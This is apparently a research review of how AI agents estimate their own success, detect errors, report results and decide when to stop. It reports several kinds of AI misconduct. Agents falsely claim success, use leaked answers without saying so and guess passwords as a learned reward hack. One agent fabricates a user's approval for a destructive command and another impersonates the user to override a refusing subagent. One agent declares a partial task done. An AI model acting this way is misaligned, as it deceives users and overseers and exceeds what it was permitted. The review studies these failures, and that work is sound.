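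When most patches fail, lower forecasts will look better calibrated whether or not the copy has found any bugs. This seems to explain all of GPT's improvement, because its forecasts fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. A simple statistical rescaling of GPT's ordinary forecasts, with no search for bugs, cut its calibration error to 0.01. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that the prompt helped Gemini and Claude find real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

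Models may also be overconfident because they favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches as well as their own. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's patches 91%. Both models therefore rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches succeeded more often over the full set of tasks. GPT's preference for its own patches could therefore reflect a real or apparent difference in quality as easily as favouritism. All four averages were far too high, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

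### How different tools affect confidence

An agent's confidence depends partly on what its tools return. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with and without tools. They compared its stated confidence on questions it got wrong in every set-up, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the result.

On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several sources, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 86% without tools to 91% with a search tool, and to 97% after reinforcement learning had taught the model to use search better. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it fell from 97% without tools to 92% with a code interpreter, and to 87% after training with one.

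Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference, since a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while a broken program returns an error message. This is plausible, but 87% is still very high confidence for a wrong answer. Giving the untrained model a code interpreter also cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so it may have become less confident because it was visibly struggling with the tool. The experiment covers only one very small model, and larger ones may react differently.

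### Training confidence on actual outcomes

A model can learn to give better probabilities if its training rewards them. Hathidara's reward for a stated confidence c is

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. When the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the last term depends on c, so the agent does best by stating c = p.

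Combining this with a reward for correct answers can reduce accuracy. In one version that Xuan and colleagues tested, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0, minus the squared error in the stated confidence. The model could therefore avoid any penalty by answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence, which earned 0, the same as a correct answer with 0% confidence. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that any correct answer earned at least 1 and no wrong answer earned more than 0. With this reward, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 45.5%, but calibration error fell only from 0.53 to 0.30.

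Hathidara's October 2026 work applies the idea to tasks with many steps. A Qwen2.5-7B agent stated its confidence at every step, and its reward depended on the outcome of the whole run. In ALFWorld, training reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, but its success rate barely changed, from 20.1% before training to between 18.9% and 20.3% after it, depending on the version of the reward.

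Much of that improvement came from the agent lowering its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which suited a game in which it usually failed. Its discrimination also improved, and AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task.

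In TextWorld, another text game, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, and it did get better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail in the first few steps. But the training also rewarded success directly, so these results don't show that better self-assessment made the agent more capable.

Feedback on outcomes can help even without training, as it did for some models in the contract experiment. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept a record of each model's past tasks, with the model's stated confidence, the result and a short lesson. After each new task, their software found the 50 most similar cases in which the model had been about equally confident, and calculated the share that had succeeded. The model then read the record and revised its estimate. The final figure was the average of this revised estimate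 and the success rate in the similar cases.

On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks across simulated apps, the record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.88 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.83 to 0.91. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the 10% of Gemini's runs with the lowest confidence, 89.2% of the rest succeeded, compared with 80.5% of all runs. Nearly all the discarded runs must therefore have failed.

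The record made little difference on SWE-bench Verified, where both models already scored about 0.8 without it. Those scores are far better than the ones Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks were easier, and the model that wrote each patch also made the estimate. The method also needs an outside judge, because when the models graded their own past work, the estimates were worse than with a record that contained no grades.

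### Newer models

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses differential equations to study shapes. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one within one or two sessions. Removing conjectures that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

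Its ranking of the problems was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of success and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have benefited from starting with the problems it rated highest. This rests on few independent cases, though, since five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems.

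The way the model chose the problems probably makes it look more overconfident than it is. If its forecasts contain random errors, the problems it rates highest will include many that it has overrated. On the other hand, the model had almost three weeks and many parallel copies to work with, much more than the forecasts assumed.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who ran the timing experiments in the previous section, also asked agents to score their own work from 0 to 100 after rebuilding programs from their compiled versions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points compared with its scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving it a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

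Opus 5's estimates of its own work may look modest simply because the work was better. It scored 96.8%, against 65.1% for Opus 4.8 in an earlier version of the experiment. When Opus 5 did badly, it still greatly overestimated its score. Opus 5 and Sol both gave themselves about 70 for their attempts to rebuild PHP, a programming language, but their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models as reviewers that accept or reject work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct work. The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected, so it is 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for Astra. These values are about the same as those of the older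 models in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

Agents judge their own success much more reliably on tasks where software can check the work. *AutoformBench* (2026) had nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. Of the 2,969 final reports in which an agent said whether it had solved the task, 2,959 matched an independent grader's verdict. In the other ten, the agent falsely claimed success.

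## Noticing errors and reporting results truthfully

An agent can estimate its chance of success at 40% without knowing what is wrong with its work. To save the task, it has to notice the error, find the cause and fix it. If it can't, it has to tell whoever will use the result about the problem.

Suppose an agent moving a company's database counts 10,000 customers on the old server but only 9,988 on the new one. It has detected an error. It locates the cause when it works out that the copying program skips names with accents, and repairs the error by copying those twelve customers separately. If the repair fails, the agent should state in its final report that twelve customers are missing.

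Any of these can go wrong by itself. The agent might blame the network and copy everything again with the same faulty program. It might make the counts match by deleting twelve customers from the old server. Or it might know exactly which customers are missing and still report that the move is complete.

### Why detection matters more on longer tasks

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in each step with probability *e*, and catches and repairs a share *d* of its mistakes. A step then leaves an uncaught mistake behind with probability *e*(1 − *d*), and the chance of getting through *n* independent steps without one is

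(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

The table gives the result for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Steps | No errors caught | 80% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 13.5% |

Catching most errors raises an agent's chance of completing a ten-step task by 8 percentage points. It more than doubles the chance for a 100-step task, and raises it from almost zero to about one in seven for a 1,000-step task.

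In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate the longest task that a model can complete with a given probability *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the limit is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. An agent with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing about 69 steps if it catches none of its errors, 346 if it catches 80% and 693 if it catches 90%. Halving the rate of uncaught errors doubles the number of steps, whether the agent makes fewer errors or catches more of them.

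The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, that one uncaught mistake ruins the task, that repairs take no extra work and always succeed, and that the agent never raises a false alarm. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a typo in a comment, so in that respect the formula is too pessimistic. The assumptions about repairs and false alarms make it too optimistic.

The share of errors an agent repairs, *d*, depends on how well it detects, locates and fixes them. An agent that manages each of these 90% of the time repairs 73% of its errors, and its chance of success over 100 steps drops from 82% to 76%. False alarms can do more damage. If the agent wrongly suspects 5% of its correct steps and breaks one in ten of those trying to fix them, its chance of success falls from 82% to 50%. A 5% false alarm rate is low compared with those of the reviewers in the BOBA study,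 where GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the correct work.

The formula has no term for admitting an error, because an honest report can't turn a failure into a success. Reporting the error still reduces the harm, since someone can fix the work before relying on it.

### How mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback generally failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves.

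Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's error rate stays constant over a long task. They gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

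Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong. Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

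Even when the history contained no errors, most models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start. They did worse still when the history contained errors, and the drop grew with the number of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a page of wrong sums most plausibly continues with another wrong sum.

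Larger models coped better with length, but not with errors in their history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but were less accurate when it did.

When Sinha and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers at all, so they seem to have escaped the influence of the mistakes by ignoring them, not by noticing them. Models without reasoning improved in a similar way when they could see only the most recent turns. Hiding earlier turns works for a running total, because everything before the last total is irrelevant, but an agent repairing software needs to remember which files it has changed.

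Asking for self-checks worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

Self-conditioning doesn't change the formula's result when a single uncaught mistake is fatal, because the run has already failed before the later mistakes occur. Self-conditioning matters when the agent can still go back and correct its mistakes. A mistake that goes unnoticed for fifty steps may cause others, so late detection leaves more to repair. Even a repaired mistake may do some harm if the wrong version stays in the context.

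Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% in the household game ALFWorld. These estimates are loose because they include any run in which an agent repeatedly made the same mistake, which may happen simply because the agent can't find a better approach.

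The controlled tests covered only open models from 2025. Most agents in late 2026 run on reasoning models, which should help, but these models don't always reason. GPT-6 Astra rarely did in the support tasks described earlier, and the Qwen3 results don't show whether a reasoning model is still protected when it doesn't reason.

### Where longer tasks break down

Real tasks mix several kinds of failure, unlike the running total, which isolates one. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by lengthening short tasks, either by inserting steps or joining tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In all four settings, success fell sharply once the tasks passed a certain length.

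A judge model sorted the failed runs by cause. In 72.5% of the failures, the cause arose while the agent was working, when it misread the environment or the instruction, planned badly, or built on an earlier mistake. Wang, Bai and colleagues attributed the other 27.5% to the agent's design. These agents made false assumptions, forgot a constraint still in their context, or lost information that no longer fitted in it.

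Building on an earlier mistake has been called "history error accumulation". In one example, an agent analysing a database creates an intermediate table but forgets to leave out deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high. The mistake is harder to spot because the totals agree with one another.

The categories describe how a failure arose, and missed errors turn up in several of them. For example, overlooking a "permission denied" message counts as misreading the environment, and treating a failed command as successful and carrying on counts as accumulating a history error, though the agent could have detected either error at once. The 72.5% therefore isn't the share of failures that better error detection would have prevented.

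The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts sorted the same 40 failed runs and agreed with a κ of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model's agreement with one of the experts was higher, at 0.84, so its labels represent one reasonable reading of the runs.

The robot tasks come closest to showing what happens without any error detection. The agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it couldn't see a dropped block and pick it up again. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as they grew longer. If each extension had added one part as hard as the first, and errors were independent, the success rate at the second level would have been 86%. Joining the parts evidently created new difficulties, such as knocking over one stack while building another.

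### How often failed agents claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed. The study used 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of the runs as failures.

Advani labelled each failure by searching the agent's last message for certain phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, and ones such as "unable" or "transferred to a human" marked an honest failure. A message with both kinds, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The table gives each label's share of the failures.

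| Domain | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. All 200 came from runs that the phrases had marked as clearly false or clearly honest, so the check doesn't show what the agents in the ambiguous runs were claiming.

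These figures are shares of failures. Across all runs, including successful ones, about 6% ended with the agent falsely reporting success. A customer who is told that the job is done can therefore usually believe it, which is partly why the false reports are hard to find.

Telecom customers in the benchmark can operate their own phones and see whether the repair worked, whereas only the agent can change an airline booking or a retail order. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but warns that the result rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The labelling may explain part of the gap, since a transfer to a human counts as an honest failure whatever the agent believed about the repair. It can't easily explain all of it, because even if every ambiguous telecom message were a false claim, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline rate. The earlier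 27.5 Mbps case fits Advani's suggestion, because that run had no simulated customer to point out that the connection was slow.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in about 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. These rates don't cleanly rank the models by honesty, because each model failed a different set of tasks. For example, a model that fails mainly when the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants has an easy opportunity to say no instead of claiming success.

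Advani also studied AppWorld's simulated apps, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent wrote "success" in 75.8%. But the models were old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is of little use for judging current agents. It also excludes two of the four agent designs, which always wrote "success" when they finished.

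In the AppWorld runs, the actions most typical of a false success were repeated reads, such as listing payments several times, followed by a claim of completion without any change to the app. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried to make a change and tried again. False claims made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest.

### Why model judges miss false claims

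An operator might ask a second model to read each trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. None was good at telling false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. The best AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's last message. Showing it the benchmark's full task specification gave 0.63, so missing task information wasn't the main problem.

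The judges relied heavily on the agent's tone. Three of them rated confidently worded runs as more complete than runs that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome. But hiding the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so most of its difficulty remains unexplained.

A program that counts words and pairs of words did much better, reaching an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks after training on labelled runs. It learns which expressions tend to accompany false claims in a particular setting, not what the customer wanted. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

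Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the program finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair because the published recall and precision figures imply that about 45% of the runs given to the judge were false successes, against about 7% of those given to the program. Even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of its false successes by flagging 10% of its runs. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.64 is better evidence.

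The AppWorld test is even weaker evidence against the judges. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed the task, but all 200 runs had failed, half with a false claim and half with an honest one. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored an AUROC of 0.5. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.95 for a program trained on the sequence of actions.

All five judges are now old models, but newer ones haven't obviously solved the problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work it reviewed in the BOBA study. The program, with its score of 0.83, isn't good enough to run unsupervised, because half of the runs it flags at the 10% setting are false alarms. When the stakes are high, Advani recommends comparing the claims directly with the state of the environment.

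### What the agent knew when it made the claim

A false report of success doesn't show whether the agent believed it. The agent may not have checked, in which case the report is misleading because it implies that the agent did. For example, if an agent reports that all tests pass without having run them, the report misrepresents what the agent did, even if the tests would have passed.

If an agent's report is wrong because the agent doesn't know about an error, giving it better information should correct the report. If the agent knows about the error and is concealing it, a stronger reason to be honest should be enough, without any new information.

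The AutoformBench results favour the view that agents' false reports come from unnoticed errors rather than dishonesty. Nearly every final report was accurate, which suggests that agents mostly tell the truth once they have a reliable answer, such as a verdict from proof-checking software. This evidence isn't decisive, because a lie about a proof is unusually easy to expose, and training may have taught the agents not to attempt one.

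Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning also suggests that its false claims were careless mistakes. Advani found that the model claimed success without checking the environment. It reasoned about why the action should have worked, then told the customer that it had. This interpretation assumes that the reasoning is a fair record of how the model reached its answer.

The newest models still fail to notice their errors when they have nothing to check against. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work in an exercise with teams of biologists. A model that wrongly believes its idea is new can report it as new without being dishonest.

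Some agents seem to fail earlier, by not checking. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June system card, describes failures drawn from 886 real sessions of the company's internal use of Claude Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Skipping a check is a failure of control that keeps the agent ignorant. The agent also fails at reporting when it doesn't say that it is guessing.

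### How training can reward false reports

Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for work that a grader accepts, nothing for work that the grader rejects, and *a* points for admitting failure. If the grader misses a share *q* of faults, an agent that knows it has failed can still earn *q* points on average by claiming success. Lying therefore earns more than admitting failure whenever *q* is greater than *a*. If admitting failure earns nothing, this is true even when the grader misses only one fault in a hundred.

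Raising *a* gives the agent less reason to try. With a grader as lenient as Claude Opus 5.5 was in the BOBA study, an admission would have to earn more than 0.77 points, and the agent could get those points by giving up. A trainer could instead subtract points for each false claim that the grader catches. When *q* is 0.77 and *a* is zero, the penalty would have to exceed *q*/(1 − *q*), or about 3.3 points, for lying to score lower on average than admitting failure.

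OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) repeats the company's earlier finding that some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes another accidental incentive. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then tested its production models on tasks without that flaw, and all of them tried to guess passwords whenever they met a login screen. The company later judged that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded or allowed a shortcut of this kind. Guessing passwords is cheating rather than lying, but it shows how a habit learned from a few badly built tasks can spread to others.

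Models also reason about how trainers will score them. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes, although the prompts hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming the grader in most of these cases, but an agent that reasons about what a grader will accept could also make the calculation above.

### Rewarding an honest confession

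OpenAI tested what happens when a model can admit mistakes without being penalized. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, a second prompt asked it to list the instructions it should have followed, state whether it had followed each one, and mention any doubts. A separate reward model scored this response, called a confession, only for honesty, and the confession could not affect the reward for the original answer.

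Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the method to an anonymous tip line where culprits can turn themselves in, collect a reward and still keep the proceeds.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. In its confession, it admitted that it hadn't met the requirement. The labels are a good example of misreporting because the model's reasoning had already indicated that the counts might be wrong.

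Most confessions are harder to interpret because the confession prompt also makes the model go through its work one instruction at a time, much as the bug-finding prompt in the previous section did. If the model confesses a fault that it didn't mention in its answer, it may have hidden the fault earlier or only just found it.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the incentive. OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions during training. The answers increasingly fooled this judge, which rated them higher while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Yet under the same judge, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. The method depends on that remaining true as models get better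 at inventing false accounts.

Averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had broken instructions in half of its responses, for example, it would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed.

OpenAI attributes almost all of these omissions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The experiment therefore supports both explanations of false reports. Models leave out faults that they can identify, and a better incentive leads them to report many of these. But an incentive can't make a model report a fault it hasn't noticed, and an agent in the middle of a long task may have made many such mistakes.

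### Misreporting in current models

Reporting has become much more truthful in some respects. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June system card reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the company's earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

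The same September assessment found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) asked it to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. A model that has become more truthful about whether it has finished a task can also remain unreliable about how it did the work. Mythos 5.1 sometimes used answers that had leaked into its coding environment without telling the user, about as often as most earlier models and much less often than Claude Opus 5.

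Anthropic reported that in a "surprising number of cases", Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. In experiments by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, the same model usually underrated its own work when rebuilding programs, so modesty in one kind of report evidently doesn't carry over to another.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 found clearer cases of misreporting. In one, a destructive command required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated a quotation from the user giving it. In another, a subagent (a second agent working under the first) refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message that falsely claimed to come from the user and said the user had personally written the review. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the false message, because Fable 5.1's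 reasoning had already identified the missing consent as the reason for the refusal.

These cases make up under 0.01% of monitored completions, and they concern permission rather than the quality of finished work. But they show that an agent trying to complete its task can invent the facts it needs.

OpenAI's newest models omit known obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This is misreporting, even when the report doesn't falsely claim success. Even for the older model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

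A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, offer evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations that accompany correct answers from those that accompany wrong ones. If a probe detects an error in a run that the agent reported as a success, the model held some information about the error, but it may not have been able to use it. The pattern the probe detected might not affect the report, so researchers would also need to alter the pattern and see whether the report changed.

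Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internals and found what it calls "knowing fabrication", as it had in its earlier models. This is the most direct sign so far that some of a model's false statements aren't honest mistakes, but it doesn't establish how many false claims of completion are knowing fabrications.

Written reasoning exposed both the approximate word counts and the impersonated user, but it may become less useful as evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its reasoning more reliably than nearly all earlier Anthropic models. If an agent leaves a known fault out of both its reasoning and its report, readers cannot tell whether it noticed the fault.

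## Deciding when to stop

An agent that has missed a defect has no evident reason to keep checking its work. Its decision to stop depends on its estimate of how likely the work is to be wrong, and that estimate is often much too low. Even with an accurate estimate, an agent can stop after identifying work that remains, or continue after finding that nothing more can be done.

### Weighing another step against its cost

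Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard rule in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). A step is worth taking if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses, usually time, and an agent should keep working until no step passes this test. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), a summary of part of a book by the same pair, gives two reasons a step can fail. Its benefit may be too small to justify the resources, or it may be unable to change anything, as when an agent rereads a report that it will submit whatever it finds.

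Suppose a finished piece of work is worth 10 points if it is correct and nothing if it contains a defect. Another check costs 1 point, and it finds and fixes an existing defect half the time. If the chance of a defect is *p*, the expected gain from one check is

*p* × ½ × 10 = 5*p*.

An agent that puts *p* at 5% expects to gain 0.25 points, which is less than it would lose by running the check, so it stops. If the true chance is 70%, the expected gain is 3.5 points and the agent should have continued. It decided correctly given its estimate, so the error is in monitoring, not control.

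If the work has at most one defect, each check that finds nothing lowers the chance that the defect is there, from 70% to 54%, then to 37%, 23% and 13%. Checking is worthwhile as long as the chance is above 20%, so the agent should make up to four checks and stop sooner if it finds the defect. This plan scores 7.05 points on average after deducting points for the checks, compared with 3 for stopping at once. Checking too much can lose nearly as many points as checking too little. An agent that follows the four-check plan when the true chance is only 5% scores about 6.1 points on average, compared with 9.5 for stopping at once.

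The estimate doesn't have to be precise, though. An agent that guesses 30% when the truth is 70% will make one check and earn 5.5 points on average. That is well short of 7.05, but it recovers more than half of what the agent with the 5% estimate lost.

### When a fixed budget is good enough

*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) applies the rule to programs that always have an answer ready and improve it the longer they run. The operator can fix the running time in advance or have the program monitor its progress and decide when to stop. A fixed time works well if the operator knows roughly how fast the answer will improve and how urgently it will be needed. Monitoring helps when some runs go much faster than others, because the program can stop the fast runs early and spend longer on the rest.

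In the points example, suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 5% chance of a defect and the other half have a 70% chance. If the agent must make the same number of checks on every task, it does best with one check, earning 7.13 points per task. If it can tell the two kinds of task apart and stops once it finds a defect, it earns 8.28. Telling them apart is therefore worth at most 1.15 points per task, and if getting this information takes more points than that, the agent would do better with the fixed number of checks. The information would be worth nothing if every task had a 5% chance of a defect.

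The simplest monitoring rule is to continue as long as one more step is expected to add more value to the result than the delay takes away. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this rule is optimal if making the comparison takes almost no time and if a step that isn't worth taking now never becomes worth taking later. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the second condition, provided that the value lost to each step's delay doesn't shrink over time.

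Returns don't always diminish. An agent replacing a software library that forty files depend on may see every test fail until it has changed the fortieth file. Looking one step ahead, it would see no gain from changing the second file and would give up. Hansen and Zilberstein's solution is to take all the later decisions into account as well. If *q* is the quality of the current result, *t* the time and *U* the value of stopping, the value of being in that position is

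*V*(*q*, *t*) = max{ *U*(*q*, *t*), E[*V*(*q*′, *t* + 1)] },

where *q*′ is the unknown quality after another step. The program stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. An operator can work out the whole policy beforehand from statistics on past runs.

All of this assumes that the program can measure the quality of its current result. Hansen and Zilberstein acknowledge that it often can't. A route planner, for example, can compute the length of its current route, but not how much shorter the best route would be. The program then has to estimate quality, and its monitoring is only as good as that estimate. An agent on an open-ended task nearly always has to rely on such an estimate.

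### Running out of time and finishing too soon

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in July, tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-analysis program or reproducing a published experiment. Each run had 90 minutes. A hidden grader gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, and a run counted as solved at 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that score. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 tasks.

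Li and colleagues sorted the unresolved runs by how they ended. In 79% the time ran out while the agent was still working, in 19% the agent chose to stop, and most of the rest ended because of faults in the harness. But these percentages cover 660 runs, and with 50 successes in 782 runs there should be 732 unresolved ones. They don't explain the missing 72. That number matches the combined failures of Grok 4.5 (33) and either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (39 each), so the breakdown may leave out two of the three strongest models. However the missing runs ended, timeouts make up between 71% and 81% of all failures and voluntary stops between 17% and 27%. Timeouts therefore remain the most common ending, but the breakdown may describe the weaker models better than the stronger ones.

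An agent can time out without having misjudged when to stop. The benchmark gave no credit for finishing early, so an agent with work left was right to keep going. If it made a mistake, it was using the 90 minutes badly. The timed-out runs weren't close to finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

The 124 runs that agents ended themselves are more informative about stopping. Kimi K2.6 typically gave up with almost all of the work undone and an average score of 0.11, while Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at an average of 0.51. In 14 runs, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 but below 0.95, which Li and colleagues call a false finish. They take these runs as a sign that agents systematically overestimate how complete their work is.

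Fourteen runs are weak evidence for that, partly because seven of them come from a single task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer and submits answers at 70 successive stages. Those seven runs, each by a different model, stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The models may have answered every stage, got some answers wrong and had nothing obvious left to do. Across the benchmark, most of the credit depends on hidden tests, so an agent that stops at 0.85 may have failed to notice errors rather than forgotten part of the task.

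### Stopping while work remains

In a less ambiguous case from *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the user wanted an analysis of hit songs from the 1940s, in a spreadsheet with one sheet for each year. Grok-Code-Fast-1 analysed only 1940. On its 66th turn it explained that the same steps would work for 1941 to 1949, wrote that the file contained the analysis "as requested", and declared the task done. According to its system prompt, declaring the task done would permanently end the run.

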